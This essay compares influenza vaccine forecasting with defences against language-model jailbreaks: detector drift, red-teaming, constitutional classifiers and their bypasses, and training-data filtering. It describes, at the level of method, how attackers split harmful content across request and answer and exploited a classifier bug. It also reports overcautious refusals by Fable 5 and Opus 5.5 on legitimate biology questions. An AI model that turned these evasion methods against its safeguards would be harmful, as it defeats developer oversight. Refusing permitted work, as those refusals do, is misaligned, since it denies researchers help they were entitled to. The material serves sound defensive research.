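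Manufacturers grow most influenza vaccine in chicken eggs. Developing a vaccine this way takes six to eight months, according to *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy* (Huddleston and Bedford, 2025). WHO therefore has to choose the vaccine strains about 12 months before the season's peak. In H3N2, the fastest-changing seasonal influenza virus, the surface protein that antibodies recognise gains three or four changes a year, so the viruses circulating at the peak may differ noticeably from those WHO chose from.

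The choice depends on worldwide surveillance. According to *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* (Meijers, Ruchnewitz and colleagues, 2024), a shared database receives reports of about 370,000 influenza cases a year from 122 countries, regions and territories, and laboratories sequence about 40,000 viruses. But in 2019, laboratories took an average of 98 days after sample collection to share a sequence, so WHO was forecasting a year ahead with data that were already about three months old.

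### Measuring the distance between strains

WHO needs to know whether immunity to one influenza virus would stop another, not just how much their genetic sequences differ. Laboratories test this with antibodies from ferrets that have caught a single strain. They measure how far they can dilute the antibodies before these stop working against that strain, then repeat the test with other strains.

Smith (2004), in *Mapping the Antigenic and Genetic Evolution of Influenza Virus*, turned such results into distances. If the antibodies still work against their own strain at a dilution of T₁, but against another strain only up to a dilution of T₂, the distance is

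D = log₂(T₁ / T₂)

Each unit of distance therefore doubles the antibody concentration needed to stop the other strain, so three units require eight times the concentration.

A computer then arranged 273 viruses and 79 antibody samples on a flat map so that the distances between them fitted the measurements as closely as possible. Laboratories had tested only 4,215 of the roughly 21,600 possible pairs, but the map gives a distance for every pair. To check the map, Smith's team used it to predict 481 of the missing results and then ran the tests. The predictions were off by an average of 0.83 units, less than one doubling.

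The map covers H3N2 from 1968 to 2003. The viruses fall into 11 clusters, mostly in order of date, with an average of 4.5 units between one cluster and the next. Vaccine makers normally change strains when the vaccine is at least two units from the viruses they expect. Genetic and antigenic distance were closely correlated, but a small genetic change sometimes moved the virus a long way on the map, and Smith could not reliably identify the clusters from sequences alone. AI may make this easier. *Integrative modeling of seasonal influenza evolution via AI-powered antigenic cartography* describes a model that places H3N2 viruses on a map using only their sequences. On the resulting maps, vaccine strains were often far from the viruses in circulation.

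### Predicting which strains will spread

A map of how well a vaccine would match each virus doesn't show which viruses will be common next winter. *A predictive fitness model for influenza* (Luksza and Laessig, 2014) estimated this from the sequences of H3N2 viruses. In the model, changes to epitopes can raise a strain's fitness by letting it escape immunity, while harmful changes elsewhere lower it. The model uses the strain's estimated fitness and its current share of infections to predict the share its descendants will have a year later.

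The example below uses invented numbers. The growth factor is how much a lineage grows relative to the virus population as a whole.

| Lineage | Share now | Growth factor | Predicted share next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | 30% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| C | 10% | 4 | 40% |

Lineage C is the rarest now but should be the most common next year. A lineage that doesn't exist yet has a current share of zero, so its predicted share is also zero, whatever its growth factor. Models of this kind can forecast competition among existing lineages but can't predict new ones.

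A good vaccine strain also has to protect against the other lineages, so the most common strain is not always the best choice. VaxSeer, an AI system from MIT, predicts how common each strain will be and how well each possible vaccine would work against it, then combines the predictions into a single score. *Influenza vaccine strain selection with an AI-based evolutionary and antigenicity model* (2025) tested it on ten past years and found that it consistently chose better-matched strains than those officially recommended. Gordon, in *MIT researchers develop AI tool to improve flu vaccine strain selection*, reports that VaxSeer's choice beat WHO's in nine of ten seasons for H3N2 and matched or beat it in six of ten for H1N1.

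Nobody has received a vaccine that VaxSeer chose, so the comparison relies on laboratory tests of antibodies, weighted by how common each virus turned out to be. WHO also has to recommend strains that companies can manufacture, a constraint that Gordon says future versions of VaxSeer could take into account. The results suggest that WHO could choose better with the data it already has, especially for H3N2, but they don't show how many more people would have avoided illness.

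### The limits of influenza forecasts

Even a good model can't predict much if a strain's advantage soon disappears. Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues (2021), in *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses*, used about two decades of H3N2 sequences to track 120 genetic changes that had risen from nothing to about 30% of viruses. If the changes had spread because of a lasting advantage, most should have kept rising. Some did, but others declined, and their average frequency stayed at about 30%. After two months, a change's earlier rise did not help predict its direction.

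The chance that a change would eventually take over was about the same as its current share, as expected from luck alone. Knowing whether a change affected an epitope generally didn't improve the prediction. H1N1 was somewhat more predictable, and its new changes tended to keep becoming more common.

There is strong evidence that H3N2 evolves to escape immunity, so Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues do not conclude that selection is unimportant. They suggest that a new variant may lose its advantage quickly, either because competing variants catch up or because it escapes the immunity of only a small part of the population. In their simulations, viral evolution was more predictable than that of real H3N2, even with strong competition between variants.

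One established forecasting method, which looks for fast-growing branches of the virus's family tree, chooses strains that are closer to future viruses than an average strain is. But Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues did equally well or slightly better with a much simpler method, which took the most common amino acid at each position of the protein among current viruses. The family-tree method seems to succeed mainly because it picks a typical virus, which is a fairly safe guess at what future viruses will look like.

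### When the forecast misses

Vaccine effectiveness is the percentage by which vaccination reduces people's risk of illness. Influenza vaccines have the lowest and most variable performance of any vaccines licensed in the United States, according to *The challenges of vaccine strain selection* (Perofsky and Nelson, 2020). *Early prediction of antigenic transitions for influenza A/H3N2* cites an average effectiveness of 33% for the H3N2 part of the vaccine from 2004 to 2015. Physician's Weekly puts effectiveness at under 20% in the winter of 2014–15, when the vaccine did not match the main strain.

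The vaccine was also mismatched in the winter of 2025–26. WHO had already chosen the northern hemisphere's vaccine when laboratories detected an H3N2 lineage called subclade K in July 2025. Subclade K then spread to every region and dominated in many countries. In tests that WHO reported, antibodies against one of the H3N2 vaccine strains worked against that strain when diluted 1 in 320, but worked against none of six recent subclade K viruses when diluted beyond 1 in 40. By Smith's formula, subclade K was at least three units from that vaccine strain, more than the usual threshold for changing the vaccine.

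The vaccine nevertheless worked about as well as in other years. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* combined results from 19 European countries and found effectiveness of 25–45% across all ages. In England, *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* reported 72–75% against hospital visits and admissions among under-18s, and 32–39% among adults. CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains* gives a Canadian figure of 37% against subclade K infections that needed medical care. *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K, Beijing, China* reported a lower figure of 23.5%.

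The laboratory tests may have looked worse than the outcome partly because the ferrets had never had influenza. Most people have, and a vaccine may strengthen immunity left over from earlier infections. But this can't be the whole explanation, because WHO also tested blood from vaccinated people and often found weaker antibodies against recent H3N2 viruses. Researchers are trying to make such human data available sooner. *Near real-time data on the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza virus* (Kikawa, Huddleston and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements produced for WHO's September 2025 meeting.

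In February 2026, WHO chose a subclade K virus as the H3N2 strain for the following winter's vaccine. The vaccine will therefore match the virus that dominated the previous season. Whether it matches the next season's virus depends on how much H3N2 changes in the meantime.

### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

Nothing like WHO's influenza surveillance network exists for jailbreaks, but researchers have collected some that people shared publicly. The prompts gathered for *Do Anything Now* in 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, because safeguards were much weaker then. *JailbreaksOverTime* checked 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks in that collection and kept only about 900. Many of the others were long role-playing stories that worked for a single purpose, and some were harmless. Jailbreaks are harder to count than influenza cases, which a laboratory can confirm with a standard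 test, because people first have to agree on what qualifies as a jailbreak.

*JailbreaksOverTime* combined these 900 with about 3,000 others to cover February to December 2023. The 3,000 come from the simulation based on website votes, not from actual use. The simulation drew on 76 jailbreaks. Half the simulated users preferred jailbreaks with the most votes, and half preferred those gaining votes fastest. The collection also includes 19,650 harmless prompts from real conversations with a chatbot.

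A detector trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Its miss rate had grown more than 25-fold, although it still caught the great majority of jailbreaks.

Retraining prevented most of this decay. Each week, the researchers had the current detector label the new prompts, then trained the next version on those labels and all the earlier data. With the detector set to block one harmless prompt in a thousand, this reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from about 4% to 0.3% over the whole period. Having people label every prompt did no better. In the final month, a detector retrained monthly did as well as one retrained weekly.

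This kind of self-training works only if the detector already recognises most new jailbreaks, because a detector that makes too many errors at the start can learn from them and get worse. When people labelled only the first week of data instead of the first month, a detector that retrained itself weekly caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, while one that was never retrained caught 98.0%. The self-trained detector did worse still when it was retrained less often, whereas retraining on human labels kept the detection rate at 99.8%.

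The experiment also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. The drift came from people discovering new jailbreaks and changing their preferences, so attackers who tested prompts against the detector could make its performance decay much faster.

### Jumps that retraining misses

Smith's map shows H3N2 viruses staying within one cluster for several years before another replaces it. Gradual change within a cluster is easier to follow than a jump to a new one. *JailbreaksOverTime* found a similar contrast when it tested the self-trained detector on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak absent from its data. The detector caught only 10% of the successful attacks of one kind and 14% of the other.

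For such cases the researchers built a second system, which checks what a prompt does instead of how it is written. When a model gives an answer that seems harmful, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak. It caught 51% of one kind of machine-generated attack and 79% of the other.

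This second system missed 4.1% of ordinary jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, while the retrained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks at the same false positive rate. The second system also needs a harmful answer to start from. It is better suited to surveillance, where it could find new kinds of jailbreak and supply examples for retraining the detector.

### Red-teaming as a forecast

Developers can look for jailbreaks that nobody has used yet by attacking their own models, often with automated attackers. Automated red-teaming is a kind of forecast by simulation. It can produce new attacks, whereas influenza fitness models predict which existing strains will spread. But a new attack is useful as a forecast only if it resembles what real attackers later do, or if a patch against it also stops their attacks.

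A detector trained on the jailbreaks people were sharing in 2023 missed most of the two machine-generated kinds in *JailbreaksOverTime*, apparently because they looked very different. A developer who had trained only on such machine-generated attacks might have been poorly prepared for the ones people were sharing, though the researchers did not test this. The researchers set out to collect jailbreaks written by people, so their data can't show how often attackers used automated methods. They considered these methods less common because they cost more and took more expertise.

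That evidence is old, and newer automated attackers write more natural prompts. After training against the automated attacker GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 resisted human-written prompt injections, which suggests that simulated attacks can prepare a model for human ones. But people had written those injections earlier, for older models, so the result does not test whether simulated attacks can anticipate new human ones. The comparison by Nasr and colleagues is less encouraging, because human red-teamers broke defences in scenarios where the automated search had failed.

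Predicting where a model is weak may be easier than predicting the attacks themselves. FAR.AI's random search found mostly the same weak areas as its expert did, and knowing those areas would help a developer even if attackers later used different prompts.

Influenza researchers test their models by withholding later data and comparing the forecast with what happened. A developer could do the same with red-teaming. It could train one classifier on the attacks its red team found by a certain date, and another only on jailbreaks already seen in use by then. Six months later, it could test both on jailbreaks that had appeared since. The second classifier is needed for comparison because, as Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues found, a forecast can look successful when a simple guess based on the present would have done just as well. If simulated attacks added little, the developer could spend the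 money on finding real jailbreaks sooner.

### What developers can see

Influenza laboratories see only a small sample of infections, whereas an AI company can in principle examine every conversation with its hosted models. But finding the jailbreaks among them is difficult, and a jailbreak that fools the safeguards may also fool the monitoring. *JailbreaksOverTime* found 54 jailbreaks in the real conversations it was using as a source of harmless prompts. It searched only prompts that had led another model to give an answer flagged as harmful, so it may have missed others.

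Each company also sees only its own users. *JailbreaksOverTime* could not test its detector on the companies' traffic because of privacy restrictions, and the voting website it relied on closed in 2024. Nobody can monitor what people do with copies of open-weight models on their own computers. Monitoring also cannot detect jailbreaks that attackers are keeping in reserve.

Developers can still get useful warning of a jailbreak when people share it publicly. Jailbreaks in 2023 typically took weeks to spread beyond Reddit and Discord, so a developer who watched those forums could often have patched one before it reached a wider public. The influenza network gives similar warnings when a strain starts to spread in one region.

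### A map of jailbreaks

Developers also lack an agreed measure of how different two jailbreaks are. Researchers often group jailbreaks by wording, as *Do Anything Now* did. This is more like comparing influenza strains by genetic sequence than by antigenic distance, because one patch can stop two jailbreaks that look different, while nearly identical jailbreaks can need separate patches.

Smith's method suggests an alternative, although applying it to jailbreaks is an extrapolation. A developer could make a separate patch for each known jailbreak, test every patch against every jailbreak, and record the reduction in attack success rate. If a patch reduced the success rate of its target jailbreak 64-fold but that of another jailbreak only fourfold, the two jailbreaks would be log₂(64/4) = 4 units apart.

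The experiment by Peng and colleagues gives a rough idea of real distances between attacks. Their classifier reduced the success of the original attacks 250-fold and that of modified versions about 16-fold, which also puts the modified versions about four units from the originals on average. These units are not equivalent to those for influenza, so the two-unit threshold for changing a vaccine doesn't apply here.

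Such a map would be worth making only if it could predict results that nobody had measured, as Smith's did. It might fail because protection between jailbreaks can be lopsided. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a model that had learned to resist a complex attack also resisted a simpler one, but learning to resist the simpler attack gave only weak protection against the complex one. Smith's map allows for some lopsidedness by giving viruses and antibodies separate positions, and a jailbreak map could do the same for attacks and patches. It would also need regular updates, because a new model may respond differently to the same patch.

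The vaccine was far from subclade K in laboratory tests but still protected many people, which is a reason not to rely on distances alone. A patch could likewise stop more or fewer real attacks than its position on a map suggested, so developers would still have to measure how often attacks succeed.

### Opponents who read the forecast

WHO's announcement of its chosen vaccine strains has no effect on the virus. The vaccine can change which strains do best only after people receive it, and most people also have immunity from past infections. But an attacker who learned which jailbreaks a developer expected could avoid them immediately. If the forecast included working examples, the attacker could use them on other companies' models.

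A developer therefore has good reason to keep its forecasts private, but attackers can still learn from its patches. If they find through testing that a whole family of jailbreaks has stopped working, they can switch to another. A forecast that was accurate when made may then fail because the developer acted on it.

Forecasting jailbreaks can still be valuable if a developer can predict which ones take the least work, even without knowing which one an attacker will try. Suppose an attacker has three jailbreaks that would take one day, three days and twenty days to turn into a working attack. Blocking the easiest raises the minimum time from one day to three, and blocking the two easiest raises it to twenty. This kind of forecast is also less vulnerable to the attacker's reaction, because an attacker who avoids the easiest attacks has to do more work.

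H3N2 is hard to predict even though viruses don't adapt deliberately. Attackers can plan and respond to forecasts, so particular jailbreaks are unlikely to be any easier to predict a year ahead. However, attackers tend to reuse what worked before, and the self-trained detector did well because most new jailbreaks in 2023 resembled old ones.

### Why fast updates need less foresight

Huddleston and Bedford measured how much influenza forecasts would improve if WHO could choose vaccine strains later or get sequences sooner. They made forecasts for past H3N2 seasons and calculated the average number of differences between the surface proteins of the predicted and actual viruses.

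| Forecast made | Differences with sequences about 3 months late | Differences with sequences about 1 month late |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months ahead | 6.78 | 6.77 |
| 9 months ahead | 6.04 | 5.84 |
| 6 months ahead | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| 3 months ahead | 3.85 | 3.32 |

When sequences arrived three months late, forecasting six months ahead instead of 12 reduced the error by about a quarter. Vaccines made with mRNA technology might make the shorter lead time possible. Regulators approved mRNA Covid-19 boosters against the Omicron variant only three months after experts recommended updating the vaccine, and several mRNA influenza vaccines have completed late-stage trials.

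Developers of hosted models can already move faster than that. Anthropic trained a new classifier and restored Fable 5 within three weeks of the June 2026 shutdown, and *JailbreaksOverTime* retrained its detector every week. Without retraining, the detector's miss rate rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month on average. If the rise were steady, a detector one week out of date would miss about 0.14 points more than a fresh one, and one a year out of date about seven points more. A developer who updates weekly can mostly keep up with attackers and gains little from knowing what they will do next year.

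Getting influenza sequences two months sooner reduced the error of a forecast three months ahead by about 14%, but made almost no difference to a forecast 12 months ahead. Delays in surveillance therefore matter more when the response is fast. This suggests that a developer who can patch a jailbreak in two days but takes two months to notice it would benefit far more from faster detection than from faster patching or a better forecast.

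Developers can't update every safeguard this quickly. *JailbreaksOverTime* points out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its built-in refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. This is one reason to use a separate classifier. Models with released weights are even harder to protect, because the developer can't recall them and has to anticipate attacks for as long as anyone might use them. That could be much longer than the single season an influenza vaccine has to cover.

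As Peng and colleagues warned, even a fast patch may come too late when a single answer could do great damage. Forecasts of specific jailbreaks are unlikely to be reliable enough to prevent the first successful attack, so the safeguard also has to stop attacks that nobody predicted.

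## Defences designed for breadth

Vaccine researchers have also tried two ways to provide protection without a forecast. One is to aim immunity at parts of a pathogen that cannot easily change, so that new variants still carry the target. The other is to cover many variants with one vaccine. Both approaches have failed in large trials, and those failures are relevant to AI safeguards built on similar ideas.

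### Broad vaccines

The surface protein that influenza antibodies recognise has a head, which changes quickly, and a stalk, which changes much less. Antibodies mostly bind to the head. A universal influenza vaccine, one that would protect against nearly all strains, has to direct the immune response towards the stalk or another stable part of the virus.

The Israeli company BiondVax made a candidate vaccine, M-001, from nine short stretches of influenza proteins that differ little between strains. In October 2020, the company announced that M-001 had not significantly reduced influenza illness in a trial of more than 12,000 people aged 50 and over. In *A chimeric hemagglutinin-based universal influenza virus vaccine approach* (2021), Nachbagauer, Feser and colleagues tried to elicit antibodies against the stalk by giving people vaccines that shared a stalk but had different, unfamiliar heads.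 The antibodies lasted at least a year and a half, but the trial was too small to show whether they prevented illness. M-001's failure is a reason for caution, because a stable target helps only if the immune response to it is strong enough to stop the virus.

HIV varies even more than influenza. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) explains that the immune system tends to focus on the most conspicuous parts of a virus. In HIV, these parts differ so much between strains that antibodies against one strain rarely stop another.

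One response was to include more of HIV's variation in the vaccine. *Progress and Recent Developments in HIV Vaccine Research* describes mosaic vaccines, whose ingredients a computer assembles from the proteins of many HIV strains. Everyone receives the same mixture, unlike in the strategy of giving different people different vaccines. Kenny, van Duijn and colleagues (2024) recount in *Immune correlates analysis of the Imbokodo (HVTN 705/HPX2008) efficacy trial* that, in early tests, one version cut monkeys' risk of infection by 94% per exposure and protected two thirds of them through six exposures.

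Mosaic vaccines then failed in people. The Imbokodo trial enrolled 2,636 people assigned female at birth in southern Africa and found an efficacy of 14.1%, with a confidence interval from −22.0% to 39.5%, so the vaccine may have done nothing. A second trial, Mosaico, enrolled 3,900 men and transgender people in Europe and the Americas. *Efficacy and safety of a mosaic HIV-1 vaccine regimen* (2025) reports an efficacy of −0.7%, so the vaccinated group fared no better than the placebo group.

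Kenny and colleagues looked for an explanation in blood samples from Imbokodo participants. They scored how well each person's antibodies bound to a range of HIV strains. Among people with low scores, they estimated an efficacy of about 12%. Just above a certain score, the estimate jumped to 62.6%, but only 9.4% of vaccinated people scored that high. The result is tentative, because the analysis included only 52 infected people and the margin of error for the higher figure again included zero. If it is right, the vaccine gave most people a narrow response even though it contained many variants. KataGo similarly trained on many versions of the ring attack without learning what they had in common.

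The monkey tests may also have been too easy. The virus researchers used on the monkeys matched the vaccine in an important region, and the viruses circulating in southern Africa matched it much less often. An AI safeguard can likewise look good when it is tested on a fixed set of familiar jailbreaks that resemble the ones it was built to stop.

After these failures, HIV researchers put more effort into broadly neutralising antibodies, which block many strains by binding to parts of the virus that vary little. A few people with HIV eventually produce them. POZ's *Next Steps Toward HIV Vaccine* explains that most people have a small number of immature immune cells that could develop into ones that make these antibodies. Germline targeting aims to bring this about with a series of different vaccines. The first activates the immature cells, and later ones guide them towards making broadly neutralising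 antibodies.

The first steps have worked in small trials. Caniels, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2025) found in *Precise targeting of HIV broadly neutralizing antibody precursors in humans* that one starting vaccine activated the intended cells in most recipients. In another trial, IAVI G002, all 17 people who received a starting vaccine and a different booster developed the intended type of immune response. A further trial, which began in South Africa in December 2025, will give 96 people vaccines from the same programme, according to Highleyman (2026).

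No human trial has yet produced the finished antibodies reliably, but IAVI's *Vaccination induces HIV bnAbs in primates, bolstering germline-targeting strategy* (2026) reports that vaccination produced broadly neutralising antibodies in a demanding animal model for the first time. About 44% of the monkeys responded, according to Pandey's *Experimental HIV Vaccine Shows Breakthrough Promise In Primate Study*. It may be years before we know whether such antibodies will protect vaccinated people. Gray (2026) expects it to be at least five years before another trial tests whether an HIV vaccine prevents infection, partly because researchers are still refining the vaccines. Drugs that prevent HIV very effectively have also made it harder to design a trial that is both ethical and informative.

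### Classifiers that judge content

An attacker can disguise a request for weapon-making instructions in many ways, but the answer is useless unless it contains the instructions. The harmful content is therefore the closest thing a jailbreak has to a fixed part. This comparison is an inference, but researchers at Anthropic have built a defence on a similar idea.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about what a classifier should allow and block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and reword these examples and combine them with known jailbreaks, and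 an automated red-teamer adds new attacks. Finally, the researchers add ordinary harmless conversations and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

This method combines both vaccine strategies. The rules describe a target that stays the same, and the altered examples cover many disguises. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for anyone to find a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers generally became more robust with more examples and more kinds of alteration.

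One classifier reads the request and another reads the answer while the model is writing it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The user may already have read the beginning, so the classifier has to recognise harm early and the system has to stop the answer immediately. One tester's apparent universal jailbreak depended on a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

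To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that these testers spent between 3,200 and 7,400 hours on it. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model's, and none contained more than five answers in full detail.

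The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to accept in a product. Sharma and colleagues then improved the method, mainly by describing harmless uses more fully and adjusting the thresholds. On a new set of rules about chemical weapons, the improved classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, they blocked more than 95% of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts, while the model's own refusals blocked 14%. But people had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so no test had yet shown that a classifier could be both usable and able to withstand determined people.

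### Reading the request and the answer together

Anthropic's later tests found gaps in this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four universal jailbreaks of a similar system, which took an average of 27 hours to find. Some attackers hid the harmful content so that neither the request nor the answer looked harmful by itself. A classifier that checked only one of the two could not detect the content, even though the content itself had not changed.

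These attacks made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues did not find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the classifier that read requests with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer in light of the request. Attackers found serious bypasses about half as often, but the new system used 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, they added a lighter classifier that checks every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the more accurate classifier. This first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it does not refuse anything itself.

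The final version uses an even cheaper first stage, called a linear probe. It calculates a score from the internal activity that the model produces anyway while writing, so it costs almost nothing to run. Training one is awkward because the labels apply to whole conversations. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to become harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to rate that paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's error by

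w = exp(z) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

where z is the probe's score for the token, averaged with those of the preceding tokens. If three tokens in a harmful answer score −2, −2 and 3, the third gets about 99% of the weight. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without penalty and learn mostly from the part where the harm appears. The weighting also heavily penalises a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer.

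In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and a weighted average of their scores determines whether the answer is blocked. The table compares the four designs. A bypass counts as serious if it obtained answers to more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious bypasses | Computing relative to the first design | Real traffic refused |
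|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The newer design clearly uses much less computing, but its gain in robustness is less certain because the testers found so few bypasses. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. The improvement in false positives is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic.

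Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one for the two-stage version during its bounty either, but experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In the month after Cunningham and colleagues published these results, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that its automated method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A classifier that judges content protects against many disguises that nobody has seen before, but attackers can still search for content that it misjudges.

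### The safety margin and its price

Blocking some requests that are probably harmless creates a safety margin, which limits what an attacker gains when a classifier misjudges a request. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and dangerous ones normally score 70 or more. An attacker finds a jailbreak that lowers any score by 15. If the classifier blocks everything from 70 upward, the attacker can get through dangerous requests that would normally score up to 84. If it blocks everything from 50 upward, the same jailbreak only works for requests that would normally score below 65, which are probably harmless. The attacker would need a jailbreak that lowers scores by more than 20 to get a dangerous request through.

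This protection also blocks harmless requests that score between 50 and 70. The margin does not stop a jailbreak strong enough to cross it, so it works best alongside a classifier that is already hard to fool.

Anthropic used an extreme version for biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. A less capable model answered the blocked requests. Anthropic knew this would frustrate students, patients and doctors, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

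In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the classifier. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not. Anthropic concedes that professional biologists therefore still can't use the model for their research.

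Much of the original margin evidently added little protection, since Anthropic gave it up once it had a better classifier. But a smaller margin leaves less room for error. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and ambiguous requests, and gives no figures comparing the two classifiers' resistance to jailbreaks.

False positives continue on other models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the researcher's blog bede.im, describes a test with a question about preparing clinical samples so that laboratories can identify the microbes in them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but its predecessor, Opus 5, and every open-weight model tested gave an answer. An expert scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. The refusal cost half as much as a complete answer from one of the open-weight models.

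This was one question with one judge, so it is weak evidence of how often such refusals happen, but it does show how a margin can be wasted. An attacker could have got a good answer elsewhere for a few cents, so Opus 5.5's refusal inconvenienced a researcher without keeping the answer from attackers. Refusals like this may also drive legitimate users to models whose developers can't monitor misuse.

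### When layers fail together

Constitutional classifiers are only one layer of a developer's defences. Suppose a developer has three layers, each of which misses one attack in 100. If their misses are independent, the chance that an attack passes all three is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000

so 10,000 attempts would produce an expected 0.01 successes. Now suppose that the layers share a weakness, and a tenth of the attacks that pass the first layer pass all three. Of the 10,000 attempts, 100 pass the first layer and 10 pass the whole system. Each layer still misses only one attack in 100, but the number of successes is a thousand times higher.

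In the second case, halving the first layer's misses would halve the successful attacks to five, provided the other layers still let through the same share of those misses. Reducing that share from a tenth to a hundredth instead would leave one successful attack. A developer may therefore gain more from adding a layer that makes different mistakes than from improving an existing one. Vaccines with several targets depend on independence in the same way.

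Sharma and colleagues tested their layers on a sample of prompts from the human testers. About 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with refusal training alone, 2% when they added a classifier on requests, and 0.5% when they also added a classifier on answers. The answer classifier therefore let through about a quarter of the attacks that had passed the other layers. To judge whether its misses were independent of theirs, one would also need its miss rate when used alone.

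Cunningham and colleagues tested independence more directly by comparing how the probe and two ordinary classifiers ranked about 7,000 jailbreak conversations from human red-teaming. The probe agreed less with the better classifier than the two classifiers did with each other, even though all three were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with the better classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to score it, which inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well. The probe, which reads the model's internal activity, seems to detect signs of harm that classifiers reading the text miss.

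Using several layers of safeguards can also hide the failure of one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the research organisation's tests of versions of OpenAI's model before its release in November 2026. With all the safeguards switched on, every version refused a set of requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. When SecureBio tested an early version without the separate classifiers, the model rarely refused, although earlier OpenAI models had refused such requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set.

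No user could have noticed this problem, because the classifiers were blocking what both layers were meant to block. But anyone who got past the classifiers would have faced little further resistance. SecureBio found the problem only because OpenAI let it test the model with a layer removed, which is a good reason to give outside testers that kind of access.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from training

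Refusals and classifiers are meant to stop a model from revealing what it knows. Developers can also try to keep it from learning dangerous material by filtering the text they train it on. If the filtering works, even a successful jailbreak reveals less. This protection does not depend on recognising attacks, so in principle it applies to all of them.

Filtering will probably work less well where a model can deduce what is missing. Hacking, for example, draws heavily on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

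Filtering should work better for specialised facts that a model can't easily deduce. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering doesn't protect against an attacker who already has the right documents and needs help understanding them.

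An October 2026 study of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, had a less encouraging result. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data. The resulting models were worse at several tasks involving viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, but nearly as good on other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models.

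Fine-tuning on proteins from the missing virus families then restored the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing, but even the largest, with three billion parameters, cost only about $80 to fine-tune. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the filtering was moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data.

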